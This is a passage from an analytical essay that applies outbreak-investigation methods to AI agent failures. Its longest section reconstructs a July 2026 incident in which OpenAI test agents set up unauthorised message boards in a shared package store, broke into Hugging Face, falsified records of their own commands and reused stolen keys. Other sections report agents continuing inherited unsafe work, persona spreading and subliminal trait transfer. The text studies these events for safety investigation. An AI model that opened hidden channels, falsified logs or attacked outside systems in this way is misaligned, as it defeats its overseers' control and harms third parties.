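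These estimates come from only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and a single assistant that affected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers also designed the behaviour to spread, so its reproduction number is weak evidence of how accidental failures spread. Every case in the simulations began with a planted file, so the researchers did not need to separate copying from independent origin.

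### People as carriers

People also copy prompts between AI systems, but this copying is much harder to reconstruct, and observers can easily miss that people were involved. For example, on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and many people took this for behaviour that had emerged among the agents themselves.

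In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to look for signs of human involvement. Agents on the forum normally woke on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, so irregular posting suggested that a person had stepped in. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, about 55% posted irregularly and 15% posted on a clearly regular schedule. Li traced four of six viral phenomena to accounts with signs of human prompting. A fifth came from suggestions in the forum's instruction file, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

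An unplanned 44-hour shutdown of the forum provided a partial check on whether irregular timing indicates human involvement, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the forum reopened, 88% had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall. However, timing had no clear association with promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts. Irregular timing may show that a person was involved, but it doesn't show where that person got the idea.

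Li also cites Lin and colleagues' finding that about a third of Moltbook's messages duplicated viral templates. This is good evidence that text was circulating, but some of it may not have passed from one agent or user to another. The forum's instruction file, a shared dependency, reached many agents directly.

### The spiral personas of 2025

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began reporting that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbots claimed to be conscious and wrote mystical texts about spirals and recursion, which their users posted online. The researcher Adele Lopez read hundreds of accounts on Reddit and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives her very uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases.

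A model update is one explanation. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. That model had been available since May 2024, but OpenAI updated it on 27 March. The better-known update that made it excessively flattering came in late April, too late to have started the rise. The 10 April update that let ChatGPT remember past chats also came too late, although users interviewed for Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* said it had made the chatbot feel like a close friend.

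A rare reaction to an update could easily have produced this many cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all starting with the same default personality. Ten thousand cases would be one for every 50,000 weekly users.

The rival explanation is that users passed the personas on. Many users posted prompts meant to awaken other people's chatbots, and in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with such a prompt. When Lopez tried several of these prompts on a later model, about half worked. *Persona Parasitology* extends this view by treating the personas as parasites that spread between users and models.

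Lopez's later article, *Parasitic AI* (CivAI, 2026), says GPT-4o usually seemed to start producing the same themes and terms without a special prompt or much encouragement. This is an informal version of sampling the model in isolation, but the article doesn't give the number of trials or how often the behaviour appeared. Still, if GPT-4o readily wrote about spirals, thousands of users posting about them is weak evidence of copying.

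Other evidence suggests that models are prone to these themes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 drifted towards spiritual language, including spirals, in conversations between copies of itself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) records claims of AI sentience in separate users' chats that began with science fiction, pseudo-philosophy or stories about cosmology. Those users may have read similar material online, though, so their chats are not a clean baseline either.

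The case for copying is stronger for models from other companies. Lopez found no direct reports of another model "waking up" for someone who hadn't already used ChatGPT, and users often moved a persona to a new model by pasting in a description of it. So similar language on several companies' models is poor evidence that it arose independently in each.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting this material. Both explanations predict this drop. If GPT-4o produced the personas by itself, the withdrawal removed their source, and if users were spreading them, the withdrawal removed the most susceptible model. Some users would probably have lost interest anyway.

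The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o produced many of the early personas unprompted and users then spread some of them to other people and models. But most of the evidence comes from one researcher's reading of public posts, and nobody has published a count of how many cases began with a shared prompt. Running the versions of GPT-4o from before and after 27 March on the same conversations, with and without the shared prompts, would test this directly, but probably only OpenAI could still do that.

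## Experiments that change the model or cut the channel

File histories and logs can show that one agent read another's text, but not whether the first agent would have failed anyway. Epidemiologists can rarely answer this kind of question, because they can't rerun an outbreak with travellers kept at home. Someone investigating AI agents can often rerun the incident. If the vendor still offers the model version and the retailers kept their settings, the investigator can rebuild an agent, give it the same tasks and change one thing at a time.

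The investigator can keep or change the model and keep or cut the channel, which gives four conditions. In each one, a first agent has already failed at some tasks, and the investigator records how often a second agent fails at the same tasks.

| | Channel closed | Channel open |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | Failures that a second copy of the model produces without contact | The same, plus failures caused by what the first agent passes on |
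| **Different model** | Failures that come from hard tasks, shared tools or weaknesses common to many models | The same, plus failures that pass between unlike models |

The difference between the columns measures the effect of contact, and the difference between the rows in the closed column measures the effect of sharing a model. If contact adds more failures in the top row than in the bottom one, sharing a model probably makes agents more susceptible. The table resembles the earlier comparison of connected and unconnected pairs, but here the investigator assigns the conditions, so retailers in a hurry can't end up mostly in one cell.

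To close the channel, the investigator can give the refund agent a copy of the contractor's instruction file with a neutral passage in place of the suspect one. Deleting the whole file would change the agent's job, and any change in its failures might come from that. Where one agent hands its work to another, the investigator can give the second agent a corrected version of the first one's output.

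The open cells usually take few runs to fill. If an agent fails 60% of the time with the suspect passage and 2% without it, 20 runs of each will almost always show the difference. But if a model invents an approval in only 10 of every million sessions, the investigator needs about 300,000 isolated runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For failures that rare, most investigators will only be able to put an upper limit on the rate.

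A rerun also shows only what the file can do. Whether it did so at a particular retailer still depends on the logs.

### Same-model failures with and without contact

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and main measure before collecting the results. Pairs of agents did retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored the answers. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another, under three conditions of 6,000 tasks each. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. Depending on the condition, the second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a Google model (Gemma 3 12B).

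When both agents ran Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on about 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%.

| Second agent's model | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 784 |
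| Different model, same vendor | 74% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 79% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were unrelated.

Changing the model clearly reduced the association, but also changing the vendor did not reduce it further. Changing vendor even seems to have made things worse when measured by the overlap in the middle column, because Ministral is a weaker model that failed on 51% of tasks, often alone, and every solo failure lowers the overlap. The odds ratio is less sensitive to how often each agent fails, and the difference between 131 and 107 was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted a fall at both steps and report that the second did not occur. They also disclose that they decided to emphasise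 the odds ratio after seeing the data. Their preregistered measure supports the main finding, as it was significantly lower for the different-vendor pair than for the same-model pair.

None of these three figures isolates the effect of sharing a model, because the channel was open in every arm. The second agent worked from the first one's output, so bad output could have caused the second failure.

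In two smaller sets of tests, which the researchers treat as secondary evidence, each agent received the task separately and never saw another agent's output. Pairs on the same model still failed together more often, with an overlap 19 to 22 percentage points higher than for pairs on different models. In one layout, two of the three workers always ran Mistral Small. Those two both failed on 83–85% of the tasks where either failed, whatever model the third worker ran. These results are the best evidence so far that the same failure can occur in several agents with nothing passing between them.

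The researchers say they have not separated the two mechanisms in the handoff. Subtracting roughly 84% from 90% to get six points would be a poor way to estimate how much the handoff added, because the layouts used different tasks and an agent that was going to fail anyway may also have received bad input.

Another part of the study suggests that the handoff strongly affected failure rates. Mistral Small failed on 37% of tasks when it received work from another copy of itself, but on only 6% when it received work from Grok 4.5, a much stronger model that failed on fewer than 2% of tasks. The study lacks an experiment that keeps the handoff but sometimes replaces the first agent's bad output with a correct one. If the second agent then succeeded, the bad output had caused its failure, and if it still failed, its own weakness was enough to cause the failure.

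Even agents that ran on different vendors' models and had no contact did not fail independently. Their association was the weakest in the main comparisons, with an odds ratio of about 18. Some tasks were presumably hard for every model. The settings may have contributed too, because they limited each answer to 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words. Under those settings, a Meta model returned nothing on 1,352 of 2,000 tasks.

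The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in both ability and origin, so the researchers suggest pairing models that fail equally often. They also ran the arms one after another, on separately drawn tasks. An investigator could improve on this by giving every arm the same tasks and alternating between arms, so that a change at the vendor partway through would not affect only one arm. The models were mid-sized and the tasks came from two fields, so the exact percentages may not apply to a frontier model handling shoe refunds.

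### When a different model fails in the same way

Separately built products can fail in the same way, which is an old problem in software. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem (Ghanem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

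Language models have much more in common than those programmers did. Ghanem notes that two models from different vendors may still share things such as public training data, an ancestor or teacher model, and the prompts and tools around them. An investigator who swaps the model but keeps the standing instructions has therefore changed only part of what the deployments share.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. The 60% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 71 models on one leaderboard, where models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-choice questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same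 company on the second leaderboard and 2 points higher on the first. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

Models from different vendors may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. When agreement is that close, an investigator should suspect a hidden common origin and choose another model for the comparison.

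Ghanem proposes a ratio for checking whether two AI systems are independent enough for one to catch the other's mistakes. It is the checker's miss rate on the other system's own errors, divided by its miss rate on errors from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Suppose a second agent reviews refunds and misses 30% of the false approvals that the refund agent invents, but only 10% of those that human testers plant. The ratio is 3, so the reviewer shares some of the refund agent's blind spots.

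Another way to choose a comparison model is to look at how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers. They measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together:

distance = (size of both together − smaller size alone) / larger size alone

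If two answers each compress to 500 bytes alone and to 700 together, the distance is 200/500 = 0.4. Answers with nothing in common would need about 1,000 bytes together, for a distance of 1. The researchers then removed the part of the distance they could predict from the answers' length and mix of characters, so the rest reflected how the models order and structure their text.

In each of ten unrelated tests, models that were further apart on this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The association was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22. When the researchers used the measure to pick groups of five models that voted on answers, the groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The measure is easy to use because it needs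 only text, and it is probably a better guide than counting vendors. Nobody has yet tried it on agents that use tools.

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios separately. They removed the part of each trade that responded sensibly to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

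In simulated markets, the researchers then fed every agent commentary claiming that the stated value of an asset was 25–30% too high. All the trades moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% to 68% did when it was misleading, depending on the model. In markets made up entirely of AI agents, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. The agents sent each other no messages, although they saw the same market price. The commentary acted as common forcing, and the two-factor experiment would not detect it if every cell received the same feed. An investigator who suspects a shared news source, search result or price list has to vary that too.

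If the refund trick turns up at a seventh retailer whose agent runs on another vendor's model, it may still have arisen there independently. Suppose the other model invents an approval once in 1,000 isolated runs, and the seventh retailer has handled 5,000 refunds. We would expect about five such failures without any contact. Transmission becomes the better explanation if the rate in isolated runs is one in a million, or if the new failure includes copied wording.

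The opposite result is ambiguous too. If the trick doesn't recur on a different model, the first model may be failing by itself, or the second may be better at ignoring the contractor's file. Only comparing runs with and without the file can distinguish these explanations.

### Starting a failure and catching one

Incident counts mix seeding with susceptibility. Wu and colleagues at Tencent separated the two in an experiment, which let them show that agents often continue unsafe work that they rarely begin. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, medical messages and refunds.

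To create the unsafe work, the researchers gave a harmful request to a version of the Qwen 27B model with weakened refusals. The model used two tools to inspect the situation, and their output showed that a rule forbade the action. It issued the command to act anyway. The researchers stopped the run before the command took effect. They then presented the unfinished history to the agent under test as its own previous work, with the single instruction "Continue". A log that the agent couldn't alter recorded what it did next.

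Each agent also faced the same scenario as a normal, legitimate task, and again as a direct request to do the harmful thing.

| Tested model | Normal task | Direct request | Unsafe work to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The normal tasks roughly show how often an agent starts the behaviour itself, and the last column shows how often it continues the behaviour when someone else supplies it. The direct request is a control, because an agent might obey any harmful instruction, whatever its form. For DeepSeek, nine of the 20 scenarios led to harm only when the agent inherited the unsafe work, and none led to harm only after a direct request. Qwen did nearly everything it was told, so inheriting the work made almost no difference.

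Qwen is also the only model in the table that received work written by the same model. Its 95% rate can't be attributed to that match, because it complied almost as often when asked directly. The other three rates, from 40% to 85%, show that an unsafe plan can pass from one company's model to another's without a shared base model.

In a follow-up, the researchers cut the inherited history short at about a quarter, a half or three-quarters of its length. GLM-5.3 Flash then did harm in 6 of 60 runs. In 22 of the 60, the shortened history ended on a complete tool command that was still waiting to run, and all six harmful runs were among these. In the other 38, it broke off in ordinary text or reasoning. A finished command may therefore matter more than a long argument for using it, although the researchers did not vary the two independently. An investigator could test the contractor's file in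 the same way, by removing one passage at a time.

In 60 shortened runs, DeepSeek did no harm but also completed no tasks safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. These runs should not be counted as resistance, so each cell of an experiment should record refusals, safe completions and stalled runs separately.

A low seeding rate does not make an outbreak unlikely when there are many agents. If an agent goes wrong spontaneously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 20 tasks will almost certainly find nothing, while 20,000 tasks will produce at least one seed about 86% of the time. What happens next depends on the channel. In the simplest version of the model that Wu and colleagues use, the reproduction number is

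number of agents that receive the unsafe work × chance that each adopts it

If each agent a seed reaches has a 55% chance of adopting the behaviour, a seed that reaches one other agent causes 0.55 further cases on average and the chain soon dies out, but a seed that reaches three causes 1.65 and the behaviour can spread.

The researchers also tested whether a channel existed, separately from what agents would do with it. They put random markers in one supposedly isolated computing environment and tried to read them from another. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, they could read all three markers. Turning off its network blocked the transfer. With Harbor, another such tool, separate networks blocked it. An investigator can run this test in an afternoon, without waiting for an agent to misbehave. A successful transfer shows only that a route was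 open, because the researchers specified where to look for the markers.

These results support only part of the claim that agents catch unsafe behaviour from each other. Each model ran each scenario only once per condition. Zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%, so the normal tasks cannot show that seeds are rare. The researchers wrote the exposure themselves, and an agent may trust what looks like its own unfinished work more than a stranger's message. No tested agent passed the behaviour on to another, so the study estimates only how easily exposure leads to unsafe behaviour under favourable conditions, which is one step in a possible chain of transmission.

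For the refund cluster, the investigator could replace the synthetic history with the actual files and messages from the first retailer. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar experiment on remedies that compares agents trained to resist unsafe work, isolated agents, agents with both protections, and agents with neither.

### Traits that pass through training data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's preference from strings of numbers, but this channel often has little effect unless the teacher and student share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The student built on that Qwen model answered "cat" 57–80% of the time, depending on the settings. The preference passed only weakly to the student built on Meta's Llama,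 which answered "cat" a few per cent of the time, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

*Beyond Owls* (2026), which tested a skill instead of a preference, came closer to filling all four cells of the two-factor table. The teacher model was good at counting letters, and student models were trained on its answers to other prompts. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained 16.8 percentage points at letter counting in one set-up and 32.5 in another, while a control student trained on answers from an ordinary copy of the model gained nothing. Contact with the teacher made practically no difference on another base model, Nemotron, where the student scored 9.5% and its control 9.3%. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

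This is probably because the numbers carry a signal that mainly affects the model that produced them. Cloud and colleagues argued that when teacher and student start from identical weights, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in the same direction the teacher moved. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes this direction as a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers can add to produce the trait. Adding the cat pattern made a model better at predicting numbers written by a cat-loving copy of itself, but helped less reliably with another model's numbers. Traits that the researchers couldn't produce by adding a pattern, such as a fondness for raccoons, didn't pass to students either.

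Researchers still disagree about how closely two models must match for transfer to occur. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from small Pythia models that differed in only one respect. Changing the order of the teacher's original training data cut the share of runs with clear transfer from 97% to 47%, and changing the starting weights cut it to 16%. Two models with the same design and training text can therefore transfer poorly to each other.

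The advantage of a shared model largely disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built on a different model transmitted more of the preference than one built on the student's own model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which traits passed between model families through ordinary prose. The claim that traits pass only between models with a common base is therefore a fair summary of most number experiments, but not of training in general.

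This channel is hard to investigate because it leaves no odd phrase to search for. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones, with each number occurring as often as it had in the teacher's. In Pythia models, this still produced 40–92% of the original effect. If a retailer fine-tuned its refund agent on another retailer's transcripts after someone had deleted every invented approval, and both agents used the same base model, the habit of inventing approvals could conceivably survive the cleaning. The experiments so far concern favourite animals and letter counting, not refunds. An investigator could test this by training two fresh copies of the base model, one on the cleaned transcripts and one on similar transcripts from an agent that never had the fault, and giving both the same refunds to process.

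## A worked case: the OpenAI agent message boards of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They coordinated on a message board they had set up without OpenAI's approval. The agents had much in common, including the test they were taking and, for most, the model they ran on. But they also sent each other tens of thousands of messages, so shared causes and spread are both plausible.

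The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use one specified flaw to break into a program and bring back a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same internal store of software packages, and some worked out how to leave messages there.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from transcripts and messages. This is the METR review mentioned earlier, whose dates OpenAI limited. METR conducted it jointly with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day.

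Here, each agent's run counts as one deployment. Two behaviours spread, and they need separate case definitions. About 1,200 agents used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves the first note for other agents in the store |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the store, erasing the old messages |
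| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the July transcripts start |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Agents are using a new board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | Another agent posts the first message on what becomes the main board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

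The onset depends on the case definition. OpenAI dates the first board entry after the replacement to 16:01 on 8 July. The founder of the main board began creating test entries at about that time and posted its first message about seven hours later, so the 16:01 entry may well have been one of its tests.

### Records without an unexposed group

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and believe they identified the agent behind six more. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, had included the agent behind the message for only about 30% of the messages about the attack.

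However, the records are nearly complete only for agents that used the board. OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, and neither report describes how the ones that never saw the board behaved. Suppose there were 30,000 agents, and 2% of the 28,800 outside the board had attacked Hugging Face by themselves. That would add about 580 attackers, all of whom a search for the board's address would have missed. Nothing in either report suggests that this happened, but unless we know what share of the agents outside the board attacked, we can't calculate how much the board raised an agent's chance of attacking.

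One of two partial substitutes for an unexposed group is the transcripts that show signs of the intrusion but don't match the search for the board. There must be roughly 100 of these, because the 285 transcripts with signs of the intrusion and the 1,196 that match the search add up to only about 1,300 after removing duplicates. Wijk and colleagues don't discuss this group separately. It would be a good place to look for agents that attacked without the board, although some of them may have used other channels.

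The other substitute is the time before each agent found the board. An investigator could compare agents that had been running equally long, some that had found the board and some that hadn't yet. Comparing each agent only with its own earlier behaviour would be less fair, because an agent that has been stuck for ten hours may be more willing to cheat than it was in the first hour.

The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read most of the material. They report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Agents on the same model tend to fail together, which made it an awkward choice. However, there was too much text to read without some AI help.

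### What the agents shared

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, so the model is an obvious possible cause, but the 95% share is weak evidence by itself. If 95% of all the agents launched ran the research model, we would see the same split even if both models were equally likely to attack. OpenAI withheld the launch numbers needed to check this.

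A cruder comparison uses the transcripts that matched the search for the board, of which 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. If the 95% and 5% shares apply to the 700 attackers, then about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, and about 29% of Sol's did. The research model may therefore have been about twice as susceptible as Sol, unless its agents ran for longer or arrived at a busier time.

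The evidence is much better for the tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of them are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference is probably due to time, since an agent stops once it solves its task but keeps exploring if it is stuck. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when it let them reason for longer.

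The agents also shared a mistaken belief that an automated checker would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a checker. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks, which would have been enough to pass, but they spent days looking for a way to fool the checker.

Normally, an odd mistake that turns up in many places suggests copying, as the misspelling did in the refund files. Here the agents got the idea from the benchmark's published paper, which any of them could have misapplied independently. The board's founder also passed it on by telling a newcomer that the checker was strict. Counting the agents that mentioned the checker before they first saw the board would show how many made the mistake on their own.

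OpenAI had run the agents with a short, generic system prompt and with its usual cybersecurity filters off. After the incident, it tested the effect of these shared settings. When it used ChatGPT's prompt and surrounding software instead, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in them could contact each other, but a drop that large suggests that the bare set-up was an important shared cause.

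### The wipe of 6 July

Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. In late June, some gained administrator control of it, and on 4 July their heavy traffic knocked it offline. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which it says erased everything on the old board. It restarted its tests the next day.

This accidentally tested how the boards originated. It removed what earlier agents had written, but left the impossible tasks and a store that all the agents could reach. If new boards had depended on agents finding old messages, no more should have appeared, at least for a while. Instead, agents were using a new board within about 20 hours of the first July transcripts.

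About five hours later, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started a second board. It did not know about the first and used a different feature of the store. According to its recorded reasoning, it noticed that other agents were using the store, concluded that its own task was impossible, and then realised that "other agents may solve same or related tasks". In its first message, it asked for ideas. July therefore had at least two seeds, if a seed is an agent that started a board without having seen another agent's messages.

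Only two of tens of thousands of agents founded a board, which would be a rate of one in 10,000 if there were 20,000 agents. Agents' true tendency to found boards is probably higher, because once a board exists, an agent that might have founded one is likely to find the existing board before starting its own.

The experiment has flaws. OpenAI mentions agents exchanging messages on a second package store on 17 June, and does not say whether anyone wiped that one. Agents had reached the public internet by the early hours of 8 July, so they could in principle have found notes earlier agents had left on a website. The main founder's reasoning gives no sign of either, but the first board's origin is less well documented. OpenAI also tightened the settings when it replaced the store, but that should have made a new board harder to start, so it doesn't weaken the case for independent origin.

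### Whether training had taught the habit

The wipe could not remove anything the models had already learned. OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while the old board existed. Agents in training had occasionally used improvised channels to help each other, and training then reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of teaching models to work together through an approved tool, and that the habit probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board in July.

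If so, training had turned the behaviour of some agents in May and June into a tendency that every copy of the model had in July. The July founders didn't get it from a message, but they weren't independent of the earlier agents either. The tendency was by then a shared dependency, even though earlier spread had helped create it. A copied phrase can become a shared dependency in much the same way when it ends up in a new model's training data.

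OpenAI's review of one training run gives this explanation only partial support. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply during training, but the overall rate stayed roughly flat. If training had mainly taught agents to look for hidden channels, we would expect the overall rate to rise too. It seems more likely that training taught them to do more with a channel once they had one.

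The first note, on 12 May, is also hard to explain as a habit learned from earlier boards, because that store had none. An agent that needed a missing file wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day. Training on the approved tool may have encouraged the first note, but an impossible task and a shared place to write were probably enough to prompt it.

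A direct test would run versions of the research model saved before and after 12 May on the same impossible tasks, each with an empty store. If only one agent in 10,000 founds a board, this would take tens of thousands of runs per version. It would take less compute to start every run from the point where PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible, and count how many agents then leave a message. Only OpenAI could do this, because it has restricted access to the model. Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

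### How agents joined the board

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Three hours later, the number of agents was 76. It would have passed 2,800 if it had kept multiplying at the earlier rate.

The board worked more like a contaminated well than like influenza, because an agent only had to look in one place and didn't have to meet another affected agent. Agents already exploring that part of the store found the messages almost at once, and many more joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. A Hawkes process with a constant background would wrongly count the arrival of each batch as spread. Correcting for this requires the number of agents running in each hour, which neither report gives.

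The joining dates alone are ambiguous, but the transcripts leave little doubt that agents were responding to each other. Many wrote that they were excited to find the messages, then posted replies. The founder wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own messages had led them to the board.

The mailboxes on the board show how misleading dates can be. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody did. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first folder. A third agent's mailbox appeared some eight hours after that. Seven minutes later, a fourth agent inspected it and wrote that it would use the new convention. The transcripts show two inventions, one mailbox of unclear origin, and one definite copy, but an investigator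 with only the four dates might infer a chain of three copies.

A technique for falsifying the record of an agent's own commands has a similar history. At least three agents seem to have managed this before the one whose version spread, although the reconstructed times could be wrong. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded, so it had little chance to tell other agents. Several agents could invent the technique, but it became common only after one of them shared ready-made code that made it easy to reuse. By the end of that day, at least 30 agents had falsified records, and the total eventually reached at least 96.

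A few agents had far more influence than the rest. One newcomer with the same task as the founder, but a much larger budget, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, the investigators found nine that had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

### How agents joined the attack

In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run had already searched Hugging Face for answers and used login details that somebody had left exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence of a connection with the July attack, so agents had probably thought of searching Hugging Face independently more than once.

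In July, the board's founder asked whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. Another agent found some working ones on the morning of 10 July and posted them. For the next 19 hours, most agents on the board kept doing other things. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the logins discovered a way to read files on one of the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it. Participation then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

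This is the strongest evidence of spread in the case. The percentages cover 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so new batches can't account for the rise. Roughly 370 or more agents changed their behavior, and neither report mentions a model update or any other outside change at that time. The posted method was new, but the shared causes had been acting on these agents all along.

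But the message would have had much less effect on agents without a shared problem. The investigators used an AI classifier to label 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the checker, which they hoped to find on Hugging Face, and only 25 as following a direct assignment. The investigators didn't check these labels carefully, but one agent gave both causes in one line of its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

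The attack is therefore a mixed case, like that of the refund agents, which needed both a susceptible model and the contractor's file. Participation might have stayed near 20% without the posted method, and far fewer agents would have had a reason to use that method if there had been no impossible tasks or imaginary checker.

The figure of over 90% covers agents that had already found an unauthorised board and stayed on it for hours, so it doesn't measure how an ordinary agent would respond. Some of these agents took part in the attack only briefly. The figure is close to the highest adoption rate in RogueHandoff-20, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because that experiment gave agents unfinished work as if it were their own.

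### The fall on 12 July

Activity on the board peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. They came from two batches with different start times, so they are unlikely to have used up their budgets together. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, though they don't know which. All eleven agents that the AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning.

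The attack seems to have died down because the agents involved stopped running, rather than because they gave it up, though on a chart the decline would look like an epidemic burning out. The investigators found very few cases in which an agent kept running but abandoned the attack on its own initiative. One agent refused to take part, and another limited what it did but continued. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

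Some agents may also have posted less because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the checker. Dividing the number of messages by the number of agents still running would help separate the two effects. If 80% of the agents stopped and messages also fell by 80%, the remaining agents were as active as before. If messages fell by 95%, the remaining agents were each sending a quarter as many on average.

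Hugging Face cut off the remaining attackers on 13 July, but the board remained. A later group of agents rediscovered it and adopted the message-signing method that the first group had developed. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found stolen key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A Hawkes process with a memory of a few hours would have classed the 19 July event as a new seed, although the agents were plainly reusing old material.

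OpenAI ended the test on 19 July. Early the next day, it disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. It removed the agents and the channel at almost the same time, so we can't tell which measure would have been enough.

### DSEWiki and the sites found later

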